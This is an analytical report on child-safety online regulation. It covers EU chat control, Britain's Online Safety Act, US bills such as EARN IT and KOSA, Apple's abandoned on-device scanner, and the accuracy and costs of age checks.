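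By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed the latest letter. According to The Brussels Times, they warn that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose the private data of millions of people. This concern applies much more to classifiers than to hash matching, for which the claimed error rates are billions of times lower. The signatories compare routine scanning to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic violence. They support the Parliament's view that only a judge should be able to authorise searches, and only against suspects.

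### What voluntary scanning has achieved

The EU has had voluntary scanning for most of the past five years, so its experience should help settle the argument. According to the German digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people, currently scan under the interim rules. The European Commission has to evaluate the results, and did so in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

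The evaluation called the available data insufficient to judge whether the scanning was proportionate, as quoted in *Chat control evaluation report* by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning. Breyer also points to high error rates and to the lack of any link between the reports and convictions, and concludes that the Commission has failed to demonstrate effectiveness. His conclusion is fair, but it does not mean that scanning is ineffective. If police forces do not record which investigations began with a company's report, it will be hard to tell from the statistics whether scanning is useful.

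The fall in reports after Facebook stopped scanning is better evidence. It shows that scanning produces many reports that would not otherwise exist, but not how many children police then found or how many offenders moved to other services. The lapse of the interim law in April 2026 gave little further opportunity to measure the effects of stopping, because several companies kept scanning without the exception, as *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reported.

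### Thorn and the Commission's advertising

Thorn, an organisation founded by the actors Ashton Kutcher and Demi Moore, sells Safer, a product that matches hashes and classifies new images. The impact assessment cited Thorn's classifier, and the organisation had campaigned for the proposal. In November 2020 Kutcher discussed the subject in a video call with Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. Thorn's representatives also met the staff of several commissioners.

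In September 2023 the journalists Giacomo Zandonini, Apostolis Fotiadis and Luděk Stavinoha described these contacts in *Who Benefits?*, an investigation for the news site Balkan Insight. They found that Thorn had declared more than €600,000 in EU lobbying costs for 2022 and had sold software worth $4.3 million to the US Department of Homeland Security. They also obtained a letter in which Johansson told Thorn that it had helped provide evidence for the draft. They traced money from the Oak Foundation, a Swiss-based charity, to several groups that supported the regulation. Johansson denied that Thorn had improper influence.

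This resembles Yandle's coalition of moral campaigners and sellers, except that Thorn was both at once. A duty to find new images could benefit Thorn because it requires a classifier, which Thorn sells. A duty to find known images would create little demand for a commercial product, since companies can already get PhotoDNA free. But the proposal required the EU Centre to give detection software away, which would have reduced sales to individual companies unless the Centre itself bought a licence. Groups with no classifier to sell also wanted the clause on new images, and the 2021 interim law already allowed searches for such images. The record shows that Thorn had access, supplied evidence and stood to gain, but not that the clause would have been missing without Thorn.

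Two officials from Europol, the EU police agency, later went to work for Thorn. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how Europol had handled the conflict of interest. The proposal's opponents also had interests at stake. Meta had invested heavily in encrypting its messaging services, and Signal, a nonprofit messaging app whose appeal rests on encryption, said it would leave the EU rather than weaken that encryption.

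In September 2023 the Commission's home affairs department also paid for advertisements on X promoting its proposed regulation in the Netherlands, Sweden and five other countries. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, discovered the campaign and pointed out that the governments of those countries had just declined to support the proposal in a Council meeting. The advertisements' targeting settings excluded users whom X associated with certain political and religious interests, including Eurosceptic parties.

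The privacy organisation noyb complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. In December 2024 the supervisor reprimanded the Commission for unlawfully processing sensitive data about people's political opinions. The supervisor did not rule on whether the advertisements were accurate or had any effect. If they were meant to change the Dutch government's position, they seem to have failed, since the government still refused to vote for compulsory scanning in 2024.

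### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

The Parliament's civil liberties committee approved a much narrower text in November 2023, by 51 votes to 2. The text kept detection orders, but only as a last resort, for a limited time, with a judge's approval, and against individuals or groups under reasonable suspicion. It excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. This restrictive text won the kind of near-unanimous support that had helped broad bills through Congress, and its supporters also presented it as child protection.

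The governments took longer to agree. In the Council, a law needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65 percent of the EU's population, so a few large countries can block it. Several governments proposed versions of compulsory scanning while chairing the Council, but none won enough support. Denmark then made scanning voluntary, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* (2025). The Council adopted a negotiating position on that basis on 26 November 2025. Critics quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025) said the text would still press companies to scan, because it rewarded or penalised services according to whether they did.

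The European Parliament wants to require searches of a few people's messages, even though digital-rights groups consider it better than the national governments at protecting privacy. The governments oppose any requirement and want companies to remain free to search everyone's messages.

| Text | Who decides on scanning | Whose messages | End-to-end encrypted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, May 2022 | A court or independent authority | Everyone on the service or part of it | Included |
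| Parliament position, November 2023 | A judge | Suspected individuals or groups | Excluded |
| Council position, November 2025 | The company | Any users | No duty to scan |
| Interim regulation, July 2026 | The company | Any users | Excluded |
| Irish draft, leaked December 2026 | The company, possibly with orders as well | Any users | No explicit exclusion |

Child-safety framing may have kept the proposal alive while it lacked a majority, although EU proposals often survive for years without one. The Commission waited eight years before giving up on a general communications privacy regulation, which had no comparable moral appeal. The framing has also limited the text. Every version restricts scanning to child sexual abuse, although EU ministers had earlier sought ways around encryption to fight terrorism.

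The interim law was due to expire while negotiations were still under way. When the EU first extended the law, the Parliament declared that it should "elapse permanently" after that extension, and EDRi reminded members of this in February 2026. In March, a majority of one vote rejected the automated assessment of unknown material, according to a post by Breyer that Tsai quotes. The Parliament and the governments did not agree on another extension, and the law expired on 3 April.

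On 2 July, the governments approved a text to restore it. At that stage, the Parliament could reject the text only with 361 votes, a majority of all its members rather than of those voting. Opponents got 314, so the law survived. Members who abstained or stayed away in effect helped to save it. Unlike the fast-track procedure in the US House, this one put the burden of gathering enough votes on the opponents. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) credits Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, with the manoeuvre that got the law through.

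### The negotiations in late 2026

By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the permanent law. The dispute moved to messages that companies can read. Meister published internal documents in which the Council's lawyers objected to any general search of private communications, even a voluntary one, but saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. The governments doubted that the Parliament's targeted orders would be much use, because police who already have a suspect can demand data from the company and examine it themselves.

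Talks on 29 September produced agreement only on the tasks of the EU Centre, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Ireland, which chaired the Council, had suggested tying scanning to "search plans", in which a company would apparently describe its technology and its precautions against errors. Even the German negotiators did not know exactly what the term meant. The Council also insisted that scanning find at least as many cases as voluntary scanning does now, which is hard to reconcile with searching only suspects.

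A German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows that the sides remained far apart. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* reports that at least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary refused to drop grooming from the list. Spain's representative cited a case in which campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Parliament's negotiators wanted to limit searches to named users and known images. Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, told Rudl that the courts would strike down any text that allowed mass surveillance. According to the cable, Ireland was considering bypassing these negotiators and approaching the leaders of the Parliament's political groups. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders.

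The agreement on encryption then began to look less certain. The German Bar Association warned that a draft leaked on 1 December would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The association fears that this would permit client-side scanning, although companies could still decline to scan encrypted messages. The draft may also combine voluntary scanning with wider detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-liberties group, called it "ridiculous" to offer both as a compromise between the two.

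The member states' ambassadors discussed the negotiating position on 2 December. The same day, the Internet Watch Foundation urged the Irish government to reach agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The next talks with the Parliament are due on 8 December, and Reuter considers a deal far from certain. If the talks fail, companies may continue voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028, so the governments that prefer voluntary scanning have less reason to accept the Parliament's terms than they had in the spring, when the interim law was about to expire.

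## Limits on encryption in Britain and the United States

No law in Britain or the United States bans end-to-end encryption, but a legislature can still make encrypted messaging difficult to offer. It can let a regulator order companies to scan messages, as the European Commission proposed. It can also remove a company's legal immunity for what its users send, or let people sue on the claim that encryption makes a product unsafe for children. Britain has chosen regulatory orders, while American legislators and state attorneys general have mostly relied on the threat of lawsuits.

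### Section 121 of the Online Safety Act

Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to order a company to use accredited software to find and take down child sexual abuse content, whether users share it publicly or privately. These orders, called "technology notices", can also cover terrorism content, but only if users share it publicly. Parliament's different treatment of the two is unusually direct evidence that child protection can justify searches of private messages that counter-terrorism cannot, though there was also a technical reason for the difference. *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (Ofcom, 2026) notes that software struggles with terrorist content because judging it can depend on context.

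None of the sections on these notices mentions encryption, but a company that receives a notice must make any design changes the software needs to work. For an encrypted service, that means scanning on users' devices or giving up the encryption.

Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must commission a report from a "skilled person", warn the company and consider its reply. It must also weigh the effects on privacy and free expression, and consider whether a less intrusive measure would work. Ministers added the report requirement in 2023, when WhatsApp, Signal and Threema were already warning that they might have to leave the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill*. Ofcom does not need a judge's approval to issue a notice, but the company can appeal.

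If no suitable software exists, Ofcom can order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find some. This kind of notice applies only to child abuse. The Act drops privacy, free expression, journalists' sources and less intrusive alternatives from the list of matters that Ofcom must particularly consider for such a notice. Perhaps the drafters thought that nobody could assess the effects of software that did not yet exist. Ofcom is still bound by human rights law.

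On 6 September 2023, Lord Parkinson, the minister who steered the Online Safety Bill through the House of Lords, tried to calm the companies by saying that Ofcom could issue a notice only "where technically feasible" (statement reproduced by the technology blog Pixel Envy). Lord Moylan, a Conservative, objected that the clause did not contain these words. Parkinson replied that if no technology met the bill's requirements for accuracy and privacy, Ofcom could not require companies to use one (Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2023)).

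His reply was only partly right. Ofcom cannot impose software that nobody has accredited, but accreditation tests accuracy, not compatibility with encryption. Parliament also wrote the "best endeavours" notice for cases where no suitable software exists. Parkinson himself, quoted in DLA Piper's *Online Safety Bill passed by the House of Lords*, defended that notice as a way to make companies develop protections for children "in encrypted environments". The assurance does not amend the Act, but it could help a company on appeal, because British courts may consult a minister's statement when a law is ambiguous.

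### No Place to Hide

While the bill was still in draft, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, paid for a campaign against Facebook's plan to encrypt its Messenger app. It hired the advertising agency M&C Saatchi and allocated about £534,000, a figure it disclosed in reply to a freedom-of-information request (Ball, in *Revealed*). The campaign, No Place to Hide, began in January 2022.

Ball obtained the agency's slides for recruiting charities. According to one slide, most people had never heard of end-to-end encryption and could therefore be "easily swayed", and the campaign "must not start a privacy vs safety debate". The agency wanted the launch to look like the work of children's charities, with little sign of the government. It also proposed putting two actors, an adult and a child, in a glass box in a public place and turning the glass opaque from time to time. The slides were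 a pitch, so they do not show which of these ideas the Home Office approved.

Three charities, Barnardo's, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and the Marie Collins Foundation, led the campaign with SafeToNet, which sells child-safety software, according to Computer Weekly's *Government funds charity campaign to warn big tech*. SafeToNet had recently received government money to develop detection tools for encrypted services. The steering group therefore included both moral campaigners and a possible seller of such tools, and the state paid for the publicity. The charities had their own reasons to take part. Rhiannon-Faye McDonald of the Marie Collins Foundation, whose abuser had recorded the abuse, said that survivors had a right to privacy too.

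The Home Office objected to encryption before it began citing child safety. In January 2015, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, David Cameron promised the intelligence services powers to break into encrypted communications, and in 2017 the home secretary, Amber Rudd, still wrote mainly about terrorists. Priti Patel, a later home secretary, cited both child abuse and terrorism. By 2022 the Home Office was funding a campaign that mentioned only children. Koomen found much the same sequence in the European Union.

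It is hard to say what the money spent on the campaign achieved. The draft bill already contained technology notices when the campaign began. Ministers added the "best endeavours" notice six months later, but they had been seeking such technology since at least 2021. Facebook still made encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023. The campaign had predicted that encryption could lead to the loss of 14 million reports of suspected abuse a year. The loss in the first year was smaller. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children counted about seven million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023, and most of the fall came from Meta, Facebook's owner.

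### Three years without a notice

Ofcom has not yet used the power. In its report on 2025, Ofcom (2026) described this part of the regime as "not active", because the government had to approve standards of accuracy before anyone could accredit software. More than 800 people and organisations had responded to Ofcom's consultation on those standards, 782 of them through a campaign by the Open Rights Group, which defends encryption.

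Several respondents asked Ofcom to rule out software that would undermine encryption, but Ofcom declined in May 2026. It reasoned that accreditation measures accuracy in the abstract, and that it should consider encryption when deciding whether to send a notice to a particular company. It also conceded that suitable technology may not currently exist. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Ofcom could now begin the process of issuing a "best endeavours" notice, which requires published standards but no accredited product.

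On 16 November Ofcom finished a separate set of rules, which will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They require large platforms to look for both new and known abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. When campaigners asked for client-side scanning, Ofcom replied that it had no power under the Act "to regulate devices". In encrypted services, platforms may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that British police have reported. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom left section 121 open as a route to client-side scanning, though it had not announced any accredited tool.

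A notice to an encrypted service would probably end up in court. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that such notices would in effect end encrypted messaging in Britain and violate the rights to privacy and free expression. The European Court of Human Rights strengthened this argument by ruling in February 2024 that Russia could not require Telegram to decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats, because decryption would weaken security for every user. Britain is bound by the same European Convention on Human Rights, but its government could reply that scanning for abuse images is narrower than decryption.

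### The EARN IT Act

An American law that ordered companies to scan could make abusers harder to convict. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own initiative. If a law compels a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude evidence the company found without a warrant. So the senators who wanted more scanning looked for a way to encourage it without requiring it.

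Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the EARN IT Act in March 2020. Under the bill, a 19-member commission under the attorney general would write "best practices" for fighting child sexual abuse material. Companies that followed them would keep their Section 230 immunity, and those that didn't would risk lawsuits and state prosecutions. The bill did not mention encryption. But Attorney General William Barr was a prominent opponent of encryption and could veto the practices, so critics expected him to use them against encrypted services.

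In July 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced most of this scheme, as *The EARN IT Act Threatens Our Online Freedoms* (Pfefferkorn, 2020) describes. The practices became advisory, and every company would lose its immunity for CSAM whether or not it followed them. Patrick Leahy, who had led the opposition to the Communications Decency Act 25 years earlier, added an amendment under which a company could not be held liable for using end-to-end encryption or lacking the keys to a message. Pfefferkorn pointed out that, oddly, companies would then have a reason to encrypt more, because they would face more lawsuits over what they could see.

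Later drafts weakened the amendment. A House version provided only that encryption could not be an "independent basis" for liability and expressly let courts consider it as evidence (Stanford Law School). The Senate sponsors used similar wording in 2022 and 2023.

| Draft | Immunity for users' CSAM | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Kept by companies that follow the best practices | Not mentioned |
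| July 2020 | Ends for all companies | Cannot be the reason for liability |
| 2022 and 2023 | Ends for all companies | Cannot be the only reason, but courts may consider it as evidence |

This small change could decide a case. Suppose a victim sues WhatsApp because users exchanged images of her there. Under Leahy's text, WhatsApp could ask the court to reject any claim that blamed it for being unable to read the messages. Under the later text, the victim could argue that WhatsApp knew about such exchanges in general, and cite its encryption as evidence that it was reckless. TechFreedom (2023), a think tank that opposed the bill, pointed out that federal criminal law on CSAM requires actual knowledge, but state laws may require only recklessness or negligence. Blumenthal had said in committee that Illinois used a recklessness standard and that other states might wish to follow it (ACLU, 2023).

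The committee approved the EARN IT Act unanimously in 2020, 2022 and 2023. Some senators had expressed serious misgivings before the 2022 vote, according to Campbell, Morris and colleagues (2022). The 2023 bill went onto the Senate calendar on 15 May, and LegiScan's *EARN IT Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action.

Party leaders did not have to explain publicly why they held no vote, and a full debate takes days that they prefer to spend on other bills. Opponents had also found objections that supporters of child protection could repeat, chiefly the risk of losing evidence against abusers. Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, offered a rival child-safety bill that would have spent $5 billion on investigators and prevention without affecting encryption.

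Shortly before the 2020 committee vote, Graham had introduced another bill, the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which would have forced companies to build in a way to decrypt data. Its sponsors justified it mainly as a way to fight terrorism and serious crime. It attracted no Democratic sponsor, and the committee never voted on it. The child-safety bill won much more support from the same senators that summer, but its explicit requirements were also much weaker.

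### The STOP CSAM Act and lawsuits over design

The STOP CSAM Act, which the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2023, would let victims sue companies directly under federal law and would create a new crime for online services that knowingly host CSAM or facilitate its exchange. EFF opposed both this bill and EARN IT, and saw some of the same problems in them. Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley reintroduced the bill in revised form in 2025, and the Judiciary Committee approved it that June. The revised bill gives an encrypted service a defence if removing the material without compromising encryption is "technologically impossible". The company would have to prove this after being sued, which a large company can afford much more easily than a small one.

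State officials have gone to court without waiting for Congress. They can get around Section 230 by arguing that a company designed its product badly, an argument a federal appeals court accepted in a 2021 case about a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast users were travelling. In February 2024 Nevada's attorney general, Aaron Ford, asked a court to stop Meta from using default encryption for Messenger users under 18 in the state. Such an order would leave encryption lawful for adults, but Meta would have to find out which users were children, and adults would lose the protection when writing to teenagers.

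New Mexico also criticised Meta's encryption in a lawsuit over the safety of children on its platforms. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer-protection law. The verdict concerned many practices, so it did not establish that encryption is a defect. Two months later Meta stopped offering encrypted chats on Instagram, saying few people used them. The lawsuits may have made that decision easier.

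Apple faces the opposite complaint, that it failed to build a scanner. Victims whose images circulated on its iCloud storage service sued the company in December 2024, and West Virginia's attorney general sued it in February 2026. The victims argue that Apple designed and announced a detection system, then chose not to use it.

### How Apple's scanner would have worked

The system that Apple announced in August 2021 for iCloud photos would have worked in five steps:

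1. Apple would put an encrypted list of fingerprints on every iPhone. It would include only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had listed.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its fingerprint with a program called NeuralHash.
3. The phone would compare the fingerprint with the list in encrypted form and attach the result to the photo as a "safety voucher". Neither the phone nor Apple could tell from a single voucher whether the photo had matched.
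4. Each match would contribute part of a key. After about 30 matches, Apple would have enough parts to open the vouchers for the matching photos, and only those.
5. An Apple employee would look at small copies of these photos. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The threshold of 30 matches protected well against false alarms. Apple assumed that one innocent photo in a million might match by mistake. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would expect 0.1 false matches, and if the errors are independent, the probability of reaching 30 is less than 1 in 10^60. But an offender with 20 listed images would also have stayed below the threshold.

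It did less against deliberate attacks. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer had extracted NeuralHash from software already on iPhones. Hours later, a researcher at Intel posted a picture of a dog and a patch of grey noise with the same fingerprint. In ImageNet, a research collection of about 1.4 million pictures, others soon found two pairs of quite different photographs that matched by chance. Two matches among about a trillion possible pairs is rare, but an ideal 96-bit fingerprint would almost certainly have produced none.

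Apple answered that this was not the final version and that a second, secret fingerprint on its servers would catch forged matches. Human reviewers would also have seen that the picture showed only a dog. Framing an innocent person would therefore have been harder than the first headlines suggested. Evasion was the more serious weakness. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt showed that small changes to a picture could alter its fingerprint, and an offender could make those changes before uploading it.

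Apple postponed the scanning system in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, on the day it announced end-to-end encryption for iCloud backups. In 2023 it told the Heat Initiative, a group that wanted Apple to revive the system, that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, an argument Apple's critics had made from the start.

### Whether scanning on the device can be safe

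The fullest version of that argument is *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers published two months after Apple's announcement. They argue that a scanner on a phone sits next to everything else on the phone, including files the owner never meant to send, and that attackers can study it there at leisure. The owner cannot check what it looks for, because the list of target images is encrypted and the images are illegal to possess. A government that wanted to find political leaflets could use the same system with a new list.

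Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at the British intelligence agency GCHQ and its cyber-security centre, replied in July 2022 with their personal views in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. They thought the critics had mistaken flaws in particular designs for flaws in the whole idea. For example, several child-protection groups in different countries could agree on each entry in the list of known images, and cryptographic proofs could show that every phone had the same list. Grooming needs a different remedy, such as software on a child's phone that could warn the child about a suspicious conversation without reporting anyone.

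The two sides agree on more of the engineering than their conclusions suggest. Abelson and colleagues do not deny that a careful design can prevent Apple from secretly adding an image to the list. They worry that a government could order Apple to add one or to lower the threshold. Levy and Robinson's proofs would make a secret change detectable, but could not stop a parliament from passing a law that requires an open one. How serious this risk is depends on the government. Levy and Robinson's proposal to warn children avoids most of the problem because no report leaves the phone, but it does nothing about adults who exchange images with each other.

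### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted iCloud backups accessible to British authorities. The order, which The Washington Post revealed the next month, was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Recipients may not disclose such notices, and the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that this one existed. Ministers defended the power as necessary against terrorism and serious crime, including child abuse.

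Apple withdrew the encrypted backups from British users and challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. The order reportedly applied to users worldwide, which angered American officials. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The Financial Times reported that the Home Office issued a new order in September, limited to British users.

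The comparison suggests that governments can attack encryption without using children as a pretext. The House of Commons passed the 2016 bill by 444 votes to 69 after a debate mostly about security, and the resulting power goes further than section 121. It covers any kind of data, works in secret, and has already led to British users losing a form of encryption, whereas Ofcom has not yet sent a notice under section 121. A senior judge must approve each order, but nobody has to publish standards of accuracy or consult the public.

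Under the 2016 power, Apple would have to be able to decrypt backups, but the authorities would still need legal authorisation to obtain the data. Section 121, by contrast, allows automatic searches of messages from people who are not suspected of anything, though in private messages Parliament permitted this only for child sexual abuse. The child-safety argument also made the policy public, because a ministry cannot recruit charities and buy advertising for an order that it refuses to acknowledge. Opponents of section 121 could therefore propose amendments and respond to a consultation, whereas Apple's customers learned of the 2025 order only from a leak.

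## Age checks and duties of care: who has to comply and at what cost

Every online rule for minors raises the problem of identifying them, as Nevada's lawsuit over Messenger did for Meta. A shop clerk selling alcohol can see that most customers are adults and ask only the others for proof of age. A website operator can't see visitors, so it must check everyone's age, guess, or treat everyone as a child.

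### How age checks work and go wrong

The strictest common method compares a passport or driving licence with a live picture of the person holding it. A bank or mobile operator can also confirm that a customer is an adult. Software can estimate age from a selfie or infer it from behaviour, such as what a user watches. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* describes a trial of verification, estimation and inference, and of "successive validation", in which a service tries an easy method first and asks for stronger proof if the result is uncertain.

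Facial age estimation has improved but is still imprecise. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the best program it had tested on a standard set of photographs was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program ten years earlier.

In a country with 100 million adults and 10 million minors, suppose an age-check program mistakes 5 percent of the adults for minors and 10 percent of the minors for adults. Five million adults would have to prove their age in some other way, and a million minors would pass. Adults would make up more than a third of the 14 million people the program stopped.

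Without changing its age-estimation program, a service can let fewer minors through only by stopping more adults, and vice versa. An adult site might ask for documents from everyone who looks under 25, a buffer known as a "challenge age". Suppose 10 million minors and 100 million adults tried to enter, and this buffer cut the share of minors who pass to 1 percent but stopped 20 percent of adults. The site would let through 100,000 minors and require 20 million adults to show documents. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* criticised services that had not used a challenge age, or had not checked that the camera was filming a live person.

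Age-check errors are most common close to the age limit, as the law firm Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions* notes about Australia's limit of 16. Documents are also less useful near the limit, since many 16-year-olds have no driving licence. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by Australia's online-safety regulator, found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they passed. If a 15-year-old has a 10 percent chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 41 percent chance of passing at least once. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts with the same face are not independent.

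### Who has to do what under four laws

| Law | Services covered | Main duty | Age checks | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) | Services that children are likely to use, and pornography sites | Assess risks to children and take proportionate steps | "Highly effective" checks for the most harmful legal content | Ofcom; fines up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
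| Australia's minimum-age law (2024) | Social media platforms | Take reasonable steps to stop under-16s having accounts | Platforms choose the method, but cannot insist on official ID | eSafety and the courts; fines up to A$49.5 million |
| US Kids Online Safety Act (Senate text, 2024; not enacted) | Platforms, games and messaging apps that minors are likely to use | Use reasonable care in designing features for under-17s | No explicit requirement | Federal Trade Commission, with states enforcing some other parts |
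| California's AB 1709 (2026) | Services that rely significantly on "addictive" features | Keep those features from under-16s | Age signal from the device, or else other state rules | Public prosecutors; up to $50,000 per affected minor |

The British law has the broadest reach. A service must assess whether children are likely to use it, and it can conclude that they aren't only if it already has age checks that keep them out. If children are likely to use it, the service must assess and reduce the risks to them. Services that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it. Services must also protect children from bullying and violent content, but not necessarily by checking users' ages before letting them in.

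These duties, in section 12 of the Act, came into force in July 2025. Within weeks, BBC journalists found that X and Reddit were hiding some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from British users who had not proved their age. The Act did not list war news as harmful to children, but a company that fears a fine may find it safer to hide a disturbing post than to decide whether an adult's access to it matters more. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) says that Britain is preparing its own social media ban for under-16s.

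Australia's Parliament passed its ban on children's social media accounts in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it. A Senate committee accepted public submissions for roughly a day. The House of Representatives approved the bill by 102 votes to 13 and the Senate by 34 to 19. Lawmakers changed the text in response to privacy objections, so a platform may ask for official identity documents only if it also offers another way to prove age. The law penalises companies, not children or their parents, and children may still view content without an account. The regulator, eSafety, initially applied the law to ten platforms, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit.

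Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, challenged Australia's social media ban for children before the High Court in November 2026, arguing that it restricts political communication, which the constitution implicitly protects. Noah Jones, a 16-year-old who was originally a plaintiff, told reporters that politicians had "masked it as this form of child safety" (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). Jones's mother said she was "fiercely afraid" of what social media does to young people, but she also opposed the ban, which she thought would leave them unprepared for dangers they would meet later anyway.

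### How the Kids Online Safety Act became narrower

Richard Blumenthal, who had co-sponsored the EARN IT Act, and the Republican Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The original bill would have required platforms to act in minors' best interests and to prevent harm from both their content and their design, including self-harm, eating disorders and other risks to minors' health. State attorneys general could have sued platforms for violations.

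More than 90 organisations, many of them LGBTQ groups, objected to the bill in November 2022. They feared that an attorney general would call information about being gay or transgender harmful, and that platforms would remove it rather than argue in court. The fear was plausible, since earlier that year Texas attorney general Ken Paxton had issued an opinion treating some medical care for transgender minors as child abuse. In a video that circulated in 2023, Blackburn named protecting children from transgender influence as a priority, then talked about the bill. Her staff said the two remarks were unconnected.

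The sponsors first replaced the bill's open-ended reference to health with a list of disorders and specified that platforms need not stop minors from deliberately searching for content. In February 2024 they limited the duty of care to "design features", such as endless scrolling, notifications and personalised recommendations. They also removed the state attorneys general's power to enforce that duty, leaving it to the Federal Trade Commission. GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign, the Trevor Project and several other LGBTQ groups then dropped their opposition.

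These changes answered the objection better than a clause promising to respect free speech would have, because they removed the officials the groups distrusted most. EFF and the ACLU still opposed the bill. The design features it covered included recommendations, so a company could still be liable for showing a depressed teenager the wrong posts. A president could also influence the commission. The bill did not require age checks, but it applied when a platform knew, or should have realised from the circumstances, that a user was a minor, so cautious companies might check ages anyway.

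Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the bill, while NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, opposed it. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a package with a children's privacy bill. Ron Wyden, one of the three senators who voted no, acknowledged that the bill had improved but still worried about LGBTQ content and encryption. The House did not vote on it, and both chambers took up the subject again with different packages in 2026.

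### AB 1709, from an account ban to a feature ban

California made a similar change within a few months. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill originally copied Australia's and would have barred under-16s from holding accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. On its *AB 1709* page, Lowenthal's office accuses social media companies of "risking the health of our kids for their profit". The American Academy of Pediatrics, the children's media group Common Sense Media and the state's police chiefs supported the bill.

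The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), a staff analysis, lists seven organisations in favour of the bill and 25 against. The opponents included NetChoice and other industry groups, as well as the ACLU's California branch, youth organisations and the Trevor Project, which runs a crisis line for young LGBTQ people. The Trevor Project argued that some of these young people have no support at home and find it online. Yandle's coalition of bootleggers and Baptists can evidently form against a rule as well as for one. The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill by 76 to 0 and, in its final form, by 78 to 0.

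The amendments nevertheless changed its central rule. A platform may now give under-16s accounts if it turns off addictive features, which the signed law defines as autoplay and feeds that choose posts using personal data. The signed law omits endless scrolling and notifications, which an earlier draft listed, but the attorney general may add features. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) still includes a finding that a minimum age for social media use is reasonable, apparently left over from the ban.

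Other differences between the drafts received less attention. The committee's analysis describes an amendment confining the law to social media platforms and any others the attorney general adds. The signed text again covers any website or app that relies significantly on addictive features, with exceptions for shopping, reviews and cloud storage. It also lacks the earlier draft's limits on how platforms may use and keep age-check data, perhaps because the two older laws it relies on have their own limits.

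Those laws determine how California will check ages. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, a parent setting up a child's phone can enter an age, and the phone tells each app only the age bracket. Without that signal, the platform must follow the state's rules on addictive feeds. The signal spares most adults a document check, but it works only if the parent enters the true age and the child uses that phone. It also moves part of the work to Apple and Google, and companies have lobbied hard over who should do it. EFF still considers the amended law a ban, because a platform that won't offer a reduced version must exclude under-16s.

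### What compliance costs

In 2022 the British government estimated that the Online Safety Bill would cost businesses about £2.5 billion over ten years, mostly for moderating content. It expected about 25,000 services to have to comply, but Ofcom has since put the number at more than 100,000. The cost estimate was made before Ofcom had written its detailed rules, and it covers much more than child protection.

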